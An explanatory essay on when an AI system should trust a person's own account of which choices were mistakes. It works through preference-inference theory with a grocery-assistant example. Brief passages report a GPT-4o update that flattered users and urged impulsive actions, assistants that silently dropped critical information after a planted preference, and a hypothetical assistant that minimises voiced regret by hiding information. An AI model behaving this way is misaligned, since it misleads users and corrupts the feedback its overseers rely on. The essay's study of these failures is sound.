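# When an AI should trust a person's own diagnosis of which choices were mistakes

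## What a person claims when they call a choice a mistake

Many AI systems estimate what people want from what they do. An online shop counts purchases, and a chatbot's developer collects ratings of its answers. But people make errors, and they often say so afterwards. Someone who calls an earlier choice a mistake is diagnosing their own behaviour. A system can accept that diagnosis or rely on its own interpretation, and either can be wrong. Deciding which to trust is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have studied parts of this problem for much longer, including how well people know why they chose, how they notice errors, and whether disowning a choice is enough to make it a mistake.

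Suppose an AI assistant orders a person's groceries. Most evenings she adds a bag of crisps, and after some weeks the assistant starts to suggest them unprompted. Then she tells it that the crisps were all a mistake. She says she only buys them because she is tired by the evening, and she is trying to eat less salt. Instacart's *Meet Clementine* (2026) describes a similar assistant, which learns from customers' stated preferences and past shopping, and builds a list from past orders when a customer asks for their usuals. PYMNTS's *Gopuff Adds AI Shopping Assistant That Predicts Next Grocery Order* (2026) describes a competitor that fills a cart from the user's habits, so a returning customer can check out with a single tap. With tools like these, a shopper can easily end up reordering things she considers mistakes.

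### Verdict, cause and standard

The shopper claims that the orders were wrong (the verdict), that she placed them because she was tired (the cause), and that they should be judged against her aim of eating less salt (the standard). People often state only the verdict and leave the listener to guess the other two.

Any one of these can be true while the other two are false. Suppose she buys as many crisps on rested days as on tired ones, and doesn't really care about salt but is repeating something she read. She is saving for a deposit on a flat, though, and the crisps use up some of that money. Her verdict is then right, but the cause and the standard are wrong. An assistant that believed her whole message would move her shopping to the morning and switch her to an unsalted brand at twice the price. Only the cause is right if tiredness does drive the orders, but she is indifferent to salt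 and would defend the crisps as a pleasure on any other day. Only the standard is right if she does care about salt, but the crisps are an unsalted kind that she buys out of habit, tired or not, and has no other reason to avoid.

People can easily give a false cause for a real choice. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants said urgency was the main factor in whether they wanted AI help with an email. Their preferences were genuine, but urgency did not predict them. The study offers two possible explanations: people recall whichever cases come to mind most easily, and needing help with a time-sensitive email sounds more professional than wanting to avoid effort. The participants weren't calling their choices mistakes, but the shopper who blames tiredness is giving the same sort of explanation.

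Calling a choice a mistake reveals little about its cause. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, looked for users who regretted acting on an AI's guidance. Its classification rules require the user to connect the regretted action to the AI's influence. A remark like "I'm so stupid" is not enough, since the person may be describing a long-standing habit. The standard by which a person judges a choice needs the same care. The shopper named hers only after weeks of buying crisps. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck had people pick the rules they wanted their decisions to satisfy before they chose between lotteries, which put the standard on record before any choice could conflict with it.

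### What people call mistakes

Researchers use the word "mistake" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. The psychologist James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, treats all error as deviation. An action that departs from what the person intended is a slip, or a lapse if memory failed. A doctor who intends to write 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has slipped. Reason calls it a mistake when the action goes as intended but the plan was inadequate to reach the goal. The economists Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, mean actions that people would not take if they could fully assess the consequences and their likelihood. Everyday speech covers all these cases and others, and what a system can learn about the person's wants varies a good deal among them.

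The shopper may have tapped crisps when she meant crispbread. If so, the order is no evidence that she likes crisps and some evidence that she wanted crispbread, so a system gains a lot from being told about the slip. Slips can hardly explain why she orders crisps on most evenings, unless the app's layout keeps causing them. Reason describes such error traps, situations that repeatedly lead different people into the same error.

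She may have chosen based on false information. If the packet was falsely labelled low-salt, there was nothing wrong with her wants or her reasoning. An assistant with the label's text can infer directly from her order that she wanted a low-salt snack.

A biased judgement is different, because she had the facts but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Köszegi and Rabin imagine a diner who bets today on whether she will later choose an appetizer or a full entrée. She bets on the entrée if she is hungry today and on the appetizer if she is full, but her eventual choice depends only on how hungry she is when she makes it. They attribute the error to projection bias, the tendency to underestimate how much our preferences will change when our state changes. Someone who orders tomorrow's snacks on an empty stomach makes the same error. A system that models the bias can allow for the hunger and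 still learn what the person likes.

A person can act against her own resolve without believing anything false. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips while hoping that the host will move the bowl. In their model, an impulsive "system 1" reaches for the next chip, while a forward-looking "system 2" has a target number in mind. They treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones, and they present this as a perspective they adopt rather than a finding. In a case like this, the shopper's statement can show which system she sides with, which her purchases don't show. Philosophers disagree about whether taking a side settles what she wants.

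Her values may also have changed. If she began to care about salt in spring, the crisps she ordered in winter suited her at the time, and she is expressing her new standard when she calls them mistakes. That is good evidence about her future orders but no evidence that she errs when tired. An assistant that treated the winter orders as failures of self-control would be correcting for a weakness she may not have.

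Finally, a sound choice can turn out badly, as when she bought six bags of crisps for guests who then cancelled. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave people descriptions of medical decisions and gambles together with their outcomes. Participants rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. Baron and Hershey note that an outcome can be proper indirect evidence about the quality of a decision when the person judging it doesn't know what probabilities the decision maker had in mind. But it isn't evidence about the decision maker's utilities, meaning what they wanted. So the assistant should infer nothing about her taste for crisps from the cancelled party.

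A person could say "those crisps were a mistake" in any of these cases, and may not know which one is theirs. In a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation body, Reason remarks that planning failures are much harder to detect than slips, and that people can go on debating them even after someone has detected them.

### How systems learn what people want

A reward function describes what a person wants by giving each outcome or action a number, with higher numbers for what the person wants more. Nobody can write out these numbers for a household's shopping, let alone for everything a chatbot might say, so systems estimate them from evidence.

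That evidence comes in several forms, and *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows how to treat them all as choices from a set of options. A purchase is a choice among the things on sale, and a rating or comparison is a choice between answers. A person who corrects a robot by pushing its arm has chosen that push over the other pushes they could have given. An instruction is also a choice, among the things the person could have said, and the system translates it into the behaviour that would fit the words. On this view, the shopper's Sunday message is another choice, in which she ranks a basket without crisps above the baskets she bought.

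The link from choices to wants is a formula for how people choose:

probability of choosing an option ∝ exp(β × reward of that option)

β measures how reliably the person picks what they want. If two options differ in reward by 1, a person with β = 0 picks between them at random, one with β = 1 picks the better option about 73 per cent of the time, and one with β = 3 about 95 per cent. The system uses the formula to find the rewards that make the observed choices likely.

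Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, applies this to language models. Lambert (2025) divides it into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers train a model to follow instructions, collect people's preferences between its answers and fit a reward model to them, and then train the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The fitting usually relies on the formula above with β set to 1. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can then reveal only differences in reward, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. Lambert describes the resulting signal as at best a proxy for the true objective.

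Corrections can be as ambiguous as remarks about mistakes. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) examined why people step in when an AI agent is using a website for them. Sometimes the agent had made a mistake, such as selecting a location filter too early. Other times the users had never stated a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, and realised they hadn't only when they saw the agent going against it. An agent that treated every intervention as a report of its own error would misunderstand the second group.

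A reported mistake is a choice that the person who made it calls a mistake. An inferred mistake is one that a system classes as a mistake from the person's behaviour, without being told. The formula allows for inferred mistakes, but only weakly. If a person picks crispbread over crisps 73 times in a hundred, it treats the other 27 choices as noise. It also treats the option a person picks most often as the one they want most. If someone eats crisps most evenings, a system using the formula will therefore infer that they strongly like crisps, unless it also has some theory of steady, repeated error.

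Köszegi and Rabin describe a way to infer a person's mistakes and preferences from behaviour, without the person reporting either. They first make a minimal assumption about what the person wants, which lets them infer the person's beliefs from bets. They then compare those beliefs with the true probabilities. If the two differ, they look for a general theory of wants and errors that explains the behaviour. In their example, a person bets on a fair coin. The bettor acts as though tails had a 50 per cent chance before seeing any flips, 55 per cent after six heads, and 45 per cent after six tails. The gambler's fallacy, the belief that the other side is "due", explains this pattern better than a taste for betting on change. Now suppose that after six heads the bettor arranges to receive blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads, and does the reverse after six tails. The bettor must prefer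 blueberries, because they are always the prize for the side the bettor thinks more likely.

An assistant might notice that the shopper leaves the crisps off the list she writes on Saturday mornings and adds them only after eight in the evening. If it assumes that the list expresses her wants, it will infer that the evening orders are mistakes. Köszegi and Rabin say that theories of this kind often need such an assumption about when people do not err. Someone else could assume that the list is for show and the evening orders are sincere, and her behaviour alone cannot rule that out.

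### Believing a false diagnosis, overriding a true one

Suppose the shopper wrote her message after a friend had teased her about her diet, and that she does want the crisps. An assistant that believes her message removes something she enjoys. OpenAI made a similar error with ratings in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o using, among other changes, a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The model became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The ratings were real but a poor guide to what was good for the people who gave them. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and accepted that it was responsible for interpreting the feedback correctly.

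A false diagnosis can also outlast the conversation in which it arose. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested assistants whose memory held a preference for short answers. The assistants left critical information out of later answers without telling the user, whether the user had stated the preference, the model had inferred it, or a web page had planted it. When a web page had planted it, two of the models tested saved it as the user's own preference every time, while another never did. In one case in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors, and its memory recorded the suggestion as the user's established choice. A grocery assistant could similarly guess that the crisps were a mistake and later retrieve the guess as something the shopper had told it.

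The opposite error is to keep supplying crisps when she meant what she wrote. A system that counts purchases will make this error, because she has bought crisps forty times and complained once. Kleinberg and colleagues compare it to a well-meaning host who sees an empty bowl and refills it. In their model, even a platform designed only to serve its users' welfare can harm them, because longer use may mean that they are enjoying it more or that they are acting more on impulse. It is still fine to refill some bowls, such as a bowl of salad. Current agents do rely on their own guesses about what users want. *iPrefBench* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone for a particular user. Its error analysis found that the agent had mishandled the user's preferences in 89 per cent of 79 failed tasks by Claude Sonnet 5 and 84 per cent of 96 by Qwen3.8-27B. For example, the agent filled in a detail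 that only the user could supply, or drew the wrong preference from the user's history.

Simple obedience would avoid that error but allow the other one. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers their preferences and acts on them can always do better than one that follows orders literally. The advantage shrinks when the robot has the wrong model of what the person cares about or of how rational they are. Milli and colleagues suggest a middle ground that errs on the side of obedience. This seems right for groceries, because the shopper is more likely to correct a missing item than an unwanted suggestion. If the assistant drops crisps that she wants, she will miss them the same evening and can say so. If it keeps suggesting crisps she would rather not have, she will often eat them, and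 each bag adds to the record that misled the assistant.

The assistant could also ask the shopper to confirm her order. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) finds that a robot has reason to ask for confirmation if its model of people includes their mistakes, but not if it disregards those mistakes. The timing of the question matters, though, because at eight in the evening the shopper may well confirm the order that she will call a mistake on Sunday.

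## Why behaviour alone cannot show which choices were mistakes

An assistant that watched the shopper for long enough might learn to predict every order she places, but it still wouldn't know which orders were mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a complete record of someone's behaviour fits any set of wants if we assume no limits on how the person might err.

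### Every reward fits every behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward function, here with values between −1 and 1. The planner p is the process, biases included, that turns the reward function into behaviour. Applying p to R yields a policy π, a full list of what the person does in every situation:

p(R) = π

The system has to infer p and R from π. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as possible by assuming π is already known perfectly, so observing more behaviour would add nothing.

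Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Suppose someone claims that all the shopper really wants is tinned sardines. If her planner produces her Saturday list, her evening orders and her Sunday message no matter what she wants, the claim fits everything she has done. The assistant therefore can't work out what she wants without some idea of how she errs.

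Her Sunday message is also part of π. A pair (p, R) has to predict that she will write it, just as it has to predict her orders, but predicting the message doesn't show whether it is true. Adding people's remarks to the data therefore isn't enough to get around the theorem. Doing so also requires assuming that such remarks tend to be accurate.

To show how badly an assistant could do if it guessed wrong, Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies systems that receive possibly false reward signals. In one example, a house robot's sensor registers maximum reward whenever the robot stands in the shower. The robot can't tell whether the false readings are the ones from the shower or the ones from baking cakes. Everitt and colleagues measure a system's "regret", the difference between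 the reward it gets and the most it could have got. They prove that if the signals can mislead in any way whatever, every strategy's worst-case regret is at least half that of any other strategy.

The proof pairs each reward function with a mirror image that fits the same evidence. Suppose the assistant puts either crisps or crispbread in each evening's basket. On one hypothesis, crisps are worth 1 to the shopper and crispbread 0, and on the mirror hypothesis the values are swapped. If the assistant supplies crisps on 70 per cent of evenings, it loses an average of 0.3 an evening on the first hypothesis and 0.7 on the second. Whatever percentage it picks, the two losses add up to 1, so one of them is at least 0.5, which is half the maximum possible loss of 1.

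This bound covers the worst case among all reward functions, including many that nobody has. A system with good reason to think the mirror image is unlikely can expect to do much better, but it can't get that reason from her behaviour.

### Why preferring simpler explanations does not help

A planner that ignores its reward function seems a contrived explanation of behaviour. Scientists usually choose among theories that fit the data by preferring the simplest, but some of the worst pairs of planner and reward function are among the simplest by the measure Armstrong and Mindermann use. That measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair.

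They construct three such pairs, which they call degenerate. The first combines the indifferent planner from the proof with a reward of zero for everything. The second combines a greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to anything else. The third negates both the planner and the reward function of the second. A negated planner flips the sign of the reward function before planning, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). The two minus signs therefore cancel, and the behaviour stays the same. Any pair can be negated in this way without changing the behaviour, including the one that most people would consider correct.

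| Pair | What the shopper wants | How she chooses | Her mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible pair (p, R) | Less salt | Follows her aim, except when she is tired in the evening | The evening crisps |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Nothing | Does the same things whatever she wants | None |
| Greedy planner, reward for her own behaviour | To do exactly what she does | Picks the action with the highest reward | None |
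| Both parts of the greedy pair negated | To do anything else | Picks the action with the lowest reward | Every choice |
| Reversed pair (−p, −R) | More salt | Flips her aim, then plans as in the sensible pair | The Saturday list and the Sunday message |

Running p on R reproduces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the policy, because each consists of the policy and a few lines of code. The reversed pair is only two minus signs longer than the sensible one. If each sign adds one bit to the program, and the system halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit, it will give the reversed pair a quarter of the sensible pair's probability. No future order will change that ratio, because both pairs predict the same orders.

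Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In the anchoring bias, an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something, and a sensible pair would have to explain why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this claim as a conjecture, and it is open to doubt. If people buy crisps because they really have aims and get tired, a program that models aims and tiredness might be the shortest way to generate their behaviour, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer. One reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), the conference that published the paper, wrote that the draft hadn't justified its complexity assumption, but found the explanation in the authors' response convincing. The reviewer saw little new in the first theorem,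 given what Everitt and colleagues had already proved, and considered the simplicity result the main contribution.

Even if the doubt is right, the reversed pair is only slightly more complex than the sensible one. Other measures of simplicity don't remove the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but one could then build other pairs that split the complexity evenly.

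Physicists can accept rival theories that make identical predictions, but an assistant also acts on the theory it adopts. Armstrong's essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. An astronomer could use either theory to compute an orbit. An assistant that adopts the sensible pair, however, stops suggesting crisps, while one that adopts the reversed pair orders extra. A comment below the essay gives a more alarming example. One system infers that people would rather drink less coffee and drink it only because they can't wake up without it. Another infers that people want heroin, because anyone who tried it would then act as if they wanted it, and that avoiding it is the mistake.

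### Rational people are ambiguous too

All of these pairs depend on uncertainty about the planner, but some ambiguity remains even when the planner is fixed. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) assumes a near-rational person and a known environment. Behaviour then determines the reward function only up to a "potential", a number attached to each situation. For example, adding 5 points for entering the kitchen and subtracting 5 for leaving it doesn't change the person's choices, because the points cancel. (With discounting, the numbers need a small adjustment.) According to Armstrong and Mindermann, watching a rational person in enough different environments can resolve this kind of ambiguity, but more environments need not help if the person is irrational.

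*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of a reward estimate that is wrong but still produces the right behaviour. The estimate equals the true reward plus the value of the situation an action leads to, minus the value of the current one. An assistant that made this error might attribute to crisps the pleasure of the film a person watches while eating them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) constructs a simple case in which a system performs very badly if it even slightly confuses what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means.

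Economists reached a related result from the assumption that people are perfectly rational. In *Choices, situations, and happiness*, Köszegi and Rabin (2008) argue that even unlimited data on people's choices can never reveal which situations make them better off, because well-being may depend on the options a person turned down. Their *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007) describes someone who is happiest when apples are the only food on offer. If candy is there too, this person eats it, because resisting it would make them even less happy. Letting them choose between the two menus may not reveal this, since a person who hates admitting to weakness may never choose the menu without candy. Similarly, the shopper might order crisps whenever the shop stocks them and never ask the assistant to hide them, yet still be happier if they were out of stock.

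### Regret as a normative assumption

To choose between pairs that produce the same behaviour, a system needs a normative assumption. This assumption separates what a person wants from how they err, and behaviour cannot confirm it. For example, the choice formula in the previous section assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones, which rules out a shopper who consistently does the reverse. Köszegi and Rabin made another normative assumption, that a bettor's desire for money doesn't depend on how a coin lands.

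In the essay *Normative assumptions: regret* (2017), Armstrong proposed that a system could assume regret carries true information about the reward function, since people often feel and express regret when things turn out differently from how they wanted. The shopper's Sunday message would then count as evidence that ordering the crisps was a mistake, and the assistant would look for a planner that explains why she keeps ordering them.

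Armstrong tests the idea on a person who receives either a sword or an iPhone, each with a 50 per cent chance, and then says "I'm happy with my gift" or "I'm unhappy with my gift". The person says "happy" after the sword and "unhappy" after the iPhone. The reward function has four weights:

- α is how much more the person values the sword than the iPhone.
- β is how much the person likes saying "happy" rather than "unhappy", whatever the gift.
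- γ is an extra liking for saying "happy" after receiving the sword.
- δ is an extra liking for saying "happy" after receiving the iPhone.

If the person is fully rational, saying "happy" after the sword means that β + γ is at least zero, and saying "unhappy" after the iPhone means that β + δ is at most zero. The behaviour doesn't constrain α, because chance picked the gift. Under the regret assumption, the person's unhappiness with the iPhone means that α is at least zero and the person prefers the sword.

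The same behaviour also fits a fully anti-rational person, who always does the opposite of what would serve them. For this person the two inequalities reverse, so that β + γ is at most zero and β + δ is at least zero. The regret assumption again makes α at least zero, which is consistent with the reversed inequalities. This person wants the sword and wants to lie about it, but always fails to lie and tells the truth instead. The regret assumption doesn't rule them out, because it determines which gift they want but not how competently they act or speak.

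Armstrong's remedy is to let the person act on the gift as well as talk about it. If they try to get the sword and later say they wanted it, the simplest explanation is that they are rational in both acting and speaking. A person who is rational in one and anti-rational in the other needs a more complicated planner. With the regret assumption in place, a preference for simplicity can therefore help identify what the person wants, especially over many variations of the experiment. The shopper's case is harder because she orders the crisps and then says she didn't want them. Even if her message is true, her planner has to include an exception for evenings. An assistant without the regret assumption could just as well conclude that she loves crisps and is embarrassed about it.

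Armstrong regards normative assumptions as part of the definition of a person's reward function, because no observation can show whether they are correct. A commenter objected that this seems to assume moral anti-realism, the view that there are no independent facts about what is good. Someone who thinks there is a fact about what the shopper wants could see the regret assumption as a fallible guide to that fact, but the assistant needs some assumption on either view.

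### Where the regret assumption breaks down

A rule that trusts what people say about their choices can easily fail when they are being polite. Armstrong imagines a person opening a present in front of the beloved but formal relative who gave it to them. Whatever the person says then is weak evidence about the gift. Similarly, the shopper might say that buying the crisps was a mistake if her doctor could read the message. A system could make exceptions for audiences like these, but the list would be long, and each exception would make the explanation more complicated. Armstrong concedes that this removes much of the help that simplicity provided.

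Another commenter imagined a "hyperregret disorder", in which a person regrets every choice. If the shopper called the crispbread, the apples and the washing-up liquid mistakes as well, her complaint about the crisps would not be evidence about crisps in particular. An assistant has her remarks about other purchases, so it could check whether she regrets only some of them. But that wouldn't show whether those purchases were mistakes, since she might regret only the foods that her friends make fun of.

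Armstrong suggests asking people whether the regret they voiced was genuine, or in which situations regret is usually genuine. The sequel, *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* (2017), points out that a person who can mislead about crisps can also mislead about whether they were sincere, and so can the people who label a database of lies. Armstrong therefore proposes that people first choose the emotions and life stories that matter, and that the system be trained to recognise them before it interprets what people tell it, but admits that this also rests on human answers. At some point the assistant has to accept an answer it can't check, but the extra questions can still be worth asking. The shopper may find it easier to say in general that she exaggerates in front of her doctor than to admit that she did so this morning.

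Armstrong also warns against building a system that merely minimises regret. An assistant whose only goal was to receive fewer messages like the one on Sunday could fill the basket with dull food that nobody has feelings about, stop showing the salt content, or stop asking what the shopper thought of the order. Each would reduce the regret she expresses without giving her more of what she wants. Some people also want to avoid regret for its own sake, which is a preference like any other. But the shopper's regret stops being useful evidence about her reward function once the assistant starts to manage it.

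### What people agree on

Although behaviour alone cannot show which choices were mistakes, people judge each other's mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to mean that people share normative assumptions. Armstrong's favourite example is anchoring, because hardly anyone thinks that people truly value paying a price close to a random number they have just heard. In one variation, a seller compliments or insults the buyer, and in another, the exchange is also broadcast to the world. Armstrong would bet that buyers pay more after a compliment. But people care about being treated well, so a higher offer after a compliment looks less like a bias, and in the broadcast version it looks perfectly rational.

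On this account, calling something a bias depends on a view about what shouldn't affect a choice. Armstrong's preference for cereal in the morning and curry at lunch isn't considered a bias, because appetite and time of day are accepted reasons to choose differently. A comment below the essay makes the same point about money pumps, which are sequences of trades that drain a person's money by exploiting inconsistent preferences. Losing money this way looks irrational only if the person doesn't enjoy the trading.

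People agree much less in other cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. Armstrong and Mindermann add that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and that the order of survey questions can alter what people say about their own values. For these reasons, they reject simply using people's own assessments of their rationality. These are good reasons not to treat the shopper's message as final, but ignoring it would be odd, since every other source of normative assumptions is also a human judgement.

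Cravings fall in between. Köszegi and Rabin describe a 2002 study by Giordano and colleagues, who asked long-term heroin addicts what they would pay for a dose of a heroin substitute at a set time in the future. Those who had recently had a dose offered significantly less than those in withdrawal, although the future dose was the same. If today's craving doesn't change what the later dose will be worth, at least one group misjudged it. Many people would accept that assumption, but they would find it harder to agree on whether the dose is good for the addict at all, or whether crisps after a long day are a weakness or a pleasure.

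### Later answers

The theorem leaves open whether evidence other than behaviour could help. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker. She may want the money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter her opponent, Bob, by losing to him. The call is consistent with both motives, but the way she decided could distinguish them. If her decision procedure estimates the odds from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, she wants the money, whereas if it judges from Bob's manner and calls when she is likely to lose, she wants to flatter him. This works only if we know what the parts of the procedure represent, which is hard to work out for a program and harder for a brain.

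Another approach is to use cases where the goal is already clear. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* discusses a server in a game who earns 1 for winning and 0 for losing. If we fix this reward and restrict what the server might believe, we can infer the server's beliefs from their choices. We can then identify the server's mistakes because everyone agrees on the standard, but there is no such score for the shopper's evenings.

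*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) questions whether there is a reward function to find. It argues that experience and social life form our preferences and keep changing them. Someone who prefers rock at one time and electronic music later has not made a mistake, but their choices don't fit a constant reward function. If this is right, looking for the one true pair is misguided. The assistant still has to decide which of the shopper's changing preferences to follow when it fills tonight's basket.

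Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) assume in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that people make mistakes at first and improve with practice. In one version, a person's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. A system can then do nearly as well as the person by guessing that the best option is whatever the person chose most recently, but it can't reliably learn how much better that option is than the others, however long it watches. In another version, people choose by the formula from the previous section, using estimates of their own tastes that become accurate over time. If the system knows β and fixes a scale for the rewards, it can work out the rewards from how often the person picks each option.

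This assumption suits someone who tries out film genres before settling on thrillers, because it treats the early choices as the mistakes. But it works against the shopper, who has had months to learn what crisps are like and still orders them. A system that assumes people learn will conclude that she wants them. To infer that a settled habit is a mistake, the system would have to assume that people fail to learn from some of their errors, and it would have to identify which ones.

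## How AI systems infer mistakes from behaviour, and where the inference fails

Most systems that learn from behaviour assume that people usually choose well and that their errors are random. The earliest methods assumed that people made no errors, according to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022), but researchers soon moved to a model called noisy rationality. It uses the choice formula from the first section, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × value), but here "value" includes everything the choice leads to later as well as its immediate reward. Mistakes in this model are independent of each other, and the more value a mistake loses, the rarer it is. The shopper's evening crisps may not fit this model, because those mistakes may be frequent and linked to one another.

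Suppose crispbread is worth 1 more to her than crisps, but tiredness adds 2 to the pull of crisps every evening. She then chooses as if crisps were worth 1 more. With β = 1, she orders them on 73 per cent of evenings, or 19 out of 26. Suppose also that the assistant knows nothing about tiredness and starts with even odds on two hypotheses, that crisps are worth 1 more to her than crispbread or 1 less. Each order of crisps multiplies the odds that she prefers crisps by 2.7, and each order of crispbread divides them by 2.7. After 26 evenings the odds are about 160,000 to 1 that she prefers crisps, and the assistant classes the seven crispbread orders as mistakes.

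Her Sunday message barely changes the odds. If the assistant treats it as one more choice with the same β, the odds fall by a factor of 2.7, to about 60,000 to 1. Watching her for longer makes the error worse, because the assistant counts each evening as independent evidence when the same tiredness causes her choices every time.

### Naming the bias

An early alternative was to describe particular errors and have the system infer which of them a person was making. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) starts with the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still fail to identify what they value. The paper keeps the noisy choice formula but adds two systematic errors. One is false belief, as when someone walks to a noodle shop without knowing that it has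 closed. The other is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value.

With k = 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as $3.23, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

The shopper's orders fit this pattern too. Suppose crisps give her 4 units of pleasure at once and take away 6 the next day. In the evening she values them at 4 − 6/2 = 1, and with β = 1 she orders them 73 per cent of the time. On Saturday, when she plans Thursday's shopping, she values them at 4/6 − 6/7, or about −0.2, so she is more likely than not to leave them off the list. Without discounting, they are worth −2 to her. An assistant that uses this model can therefore conclude from the same evening orders that she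 would be better off without crisps. It still needs the normative assumption that the undiscounted total is what she really wants.

Evans and colleagues also distinguish people who foresee their own temptation from people who don't. Their character Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but expects to give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Her detour is evidence that she expects to be tempted, because it would be pointless for someone who wasn't. A shopper who asks the assistant to hide the crisps after 8 p.m. gives it the same sort of evidence.

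Evans and colleagues tested their model by comparing its inferences with those of 50 human judges, who saw a character go to the doughnut shop twice and take the detour to the café once. Of the judges, 54 per cent thought the character preferred the café, and the model gave this a probability of 59 per cent. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. The judges clearly weren't just counting visits, but the margin of error was 7 points either way, so they may have been evenly split. Their 54 per cent is also a share of people, not a degree of confidence like the model's 59 per cent.

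In another experiment, with 120 people, the judges favoured temptation as the explanation, but they had already seen the character go to the café twice. Other participants, who saw no earlier visits and weren't told what the character knew, more often suggested a false belief or a simple preference, such as liking the second doughnut shop better than the first. Nobody could check which explanation was right, because the characters were fictional and had no real preferences. The experiments therefore show that the model's explanations of behaviour roughly match people's, so the model offers a way to build people's shared normative assumptions into a system.

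### When the model of the person is wrong

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) measured how much damage a wrong model of a person's bias does. The study used simulated people because the researchers could not have known real people's true reward functions. They made the simulated people short-sighted, too optimistic, averse to losses, or too sure of their control over chance by altering the equation that a perfect planner would use. A system then tried to recover each person's reward function, using either the correct model of the bias or the noisy-rationality formula.

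Using the noisy-rationality formula on a biased person could be worse than making no inference. Chan and colleagues scored each system by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the truth. In the shopper's case, an assistant that learns nothing gives the truth a probability of one half, so its loss is 0.69. The assistant that watched her for 26 evenings gives the truth a probability of about 1 in 160,000, so its loss is 12.

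But a bias can help a system that models it correctly. In one simulation, a driver had to merge into traffic, and the system had to work out which of four reward functions the driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whichever reward function they had, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged if they didn't. Whether they made this mistake gave the system about as much information as the answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question. Random errors can help too, because their frequency shows how much a person cares about the difference between two options. Someone who never errs picks the better option whether it is slightly or vastly better.

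If the assistant knew that tiredness adds 2 to the appeal of crisps, it could subtract 2 from the value it infers from the shopper's orders and find that crispbread is worth 1 more to her than crisps. Any guess above 1 would still lead it to conclude, correctly, that she prefers crispbread. Chan and colleagues similarly found that, in many cases, a system that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. The shopper's remark about being tired could therefore help the assistant more than her verdict, if the remark is true.

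Researchers often simply set β to 1. In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. A system with a high β treats every choice as near proof of what the person wants, so each mistake exponentially lowers the probability it gives the true reward function. With β = 3, the shopper's 26 evenings would produce odds of about 4 million billion to 1 that she prefers crisps. With β = 0.1, the odds would be about 3 to 1.

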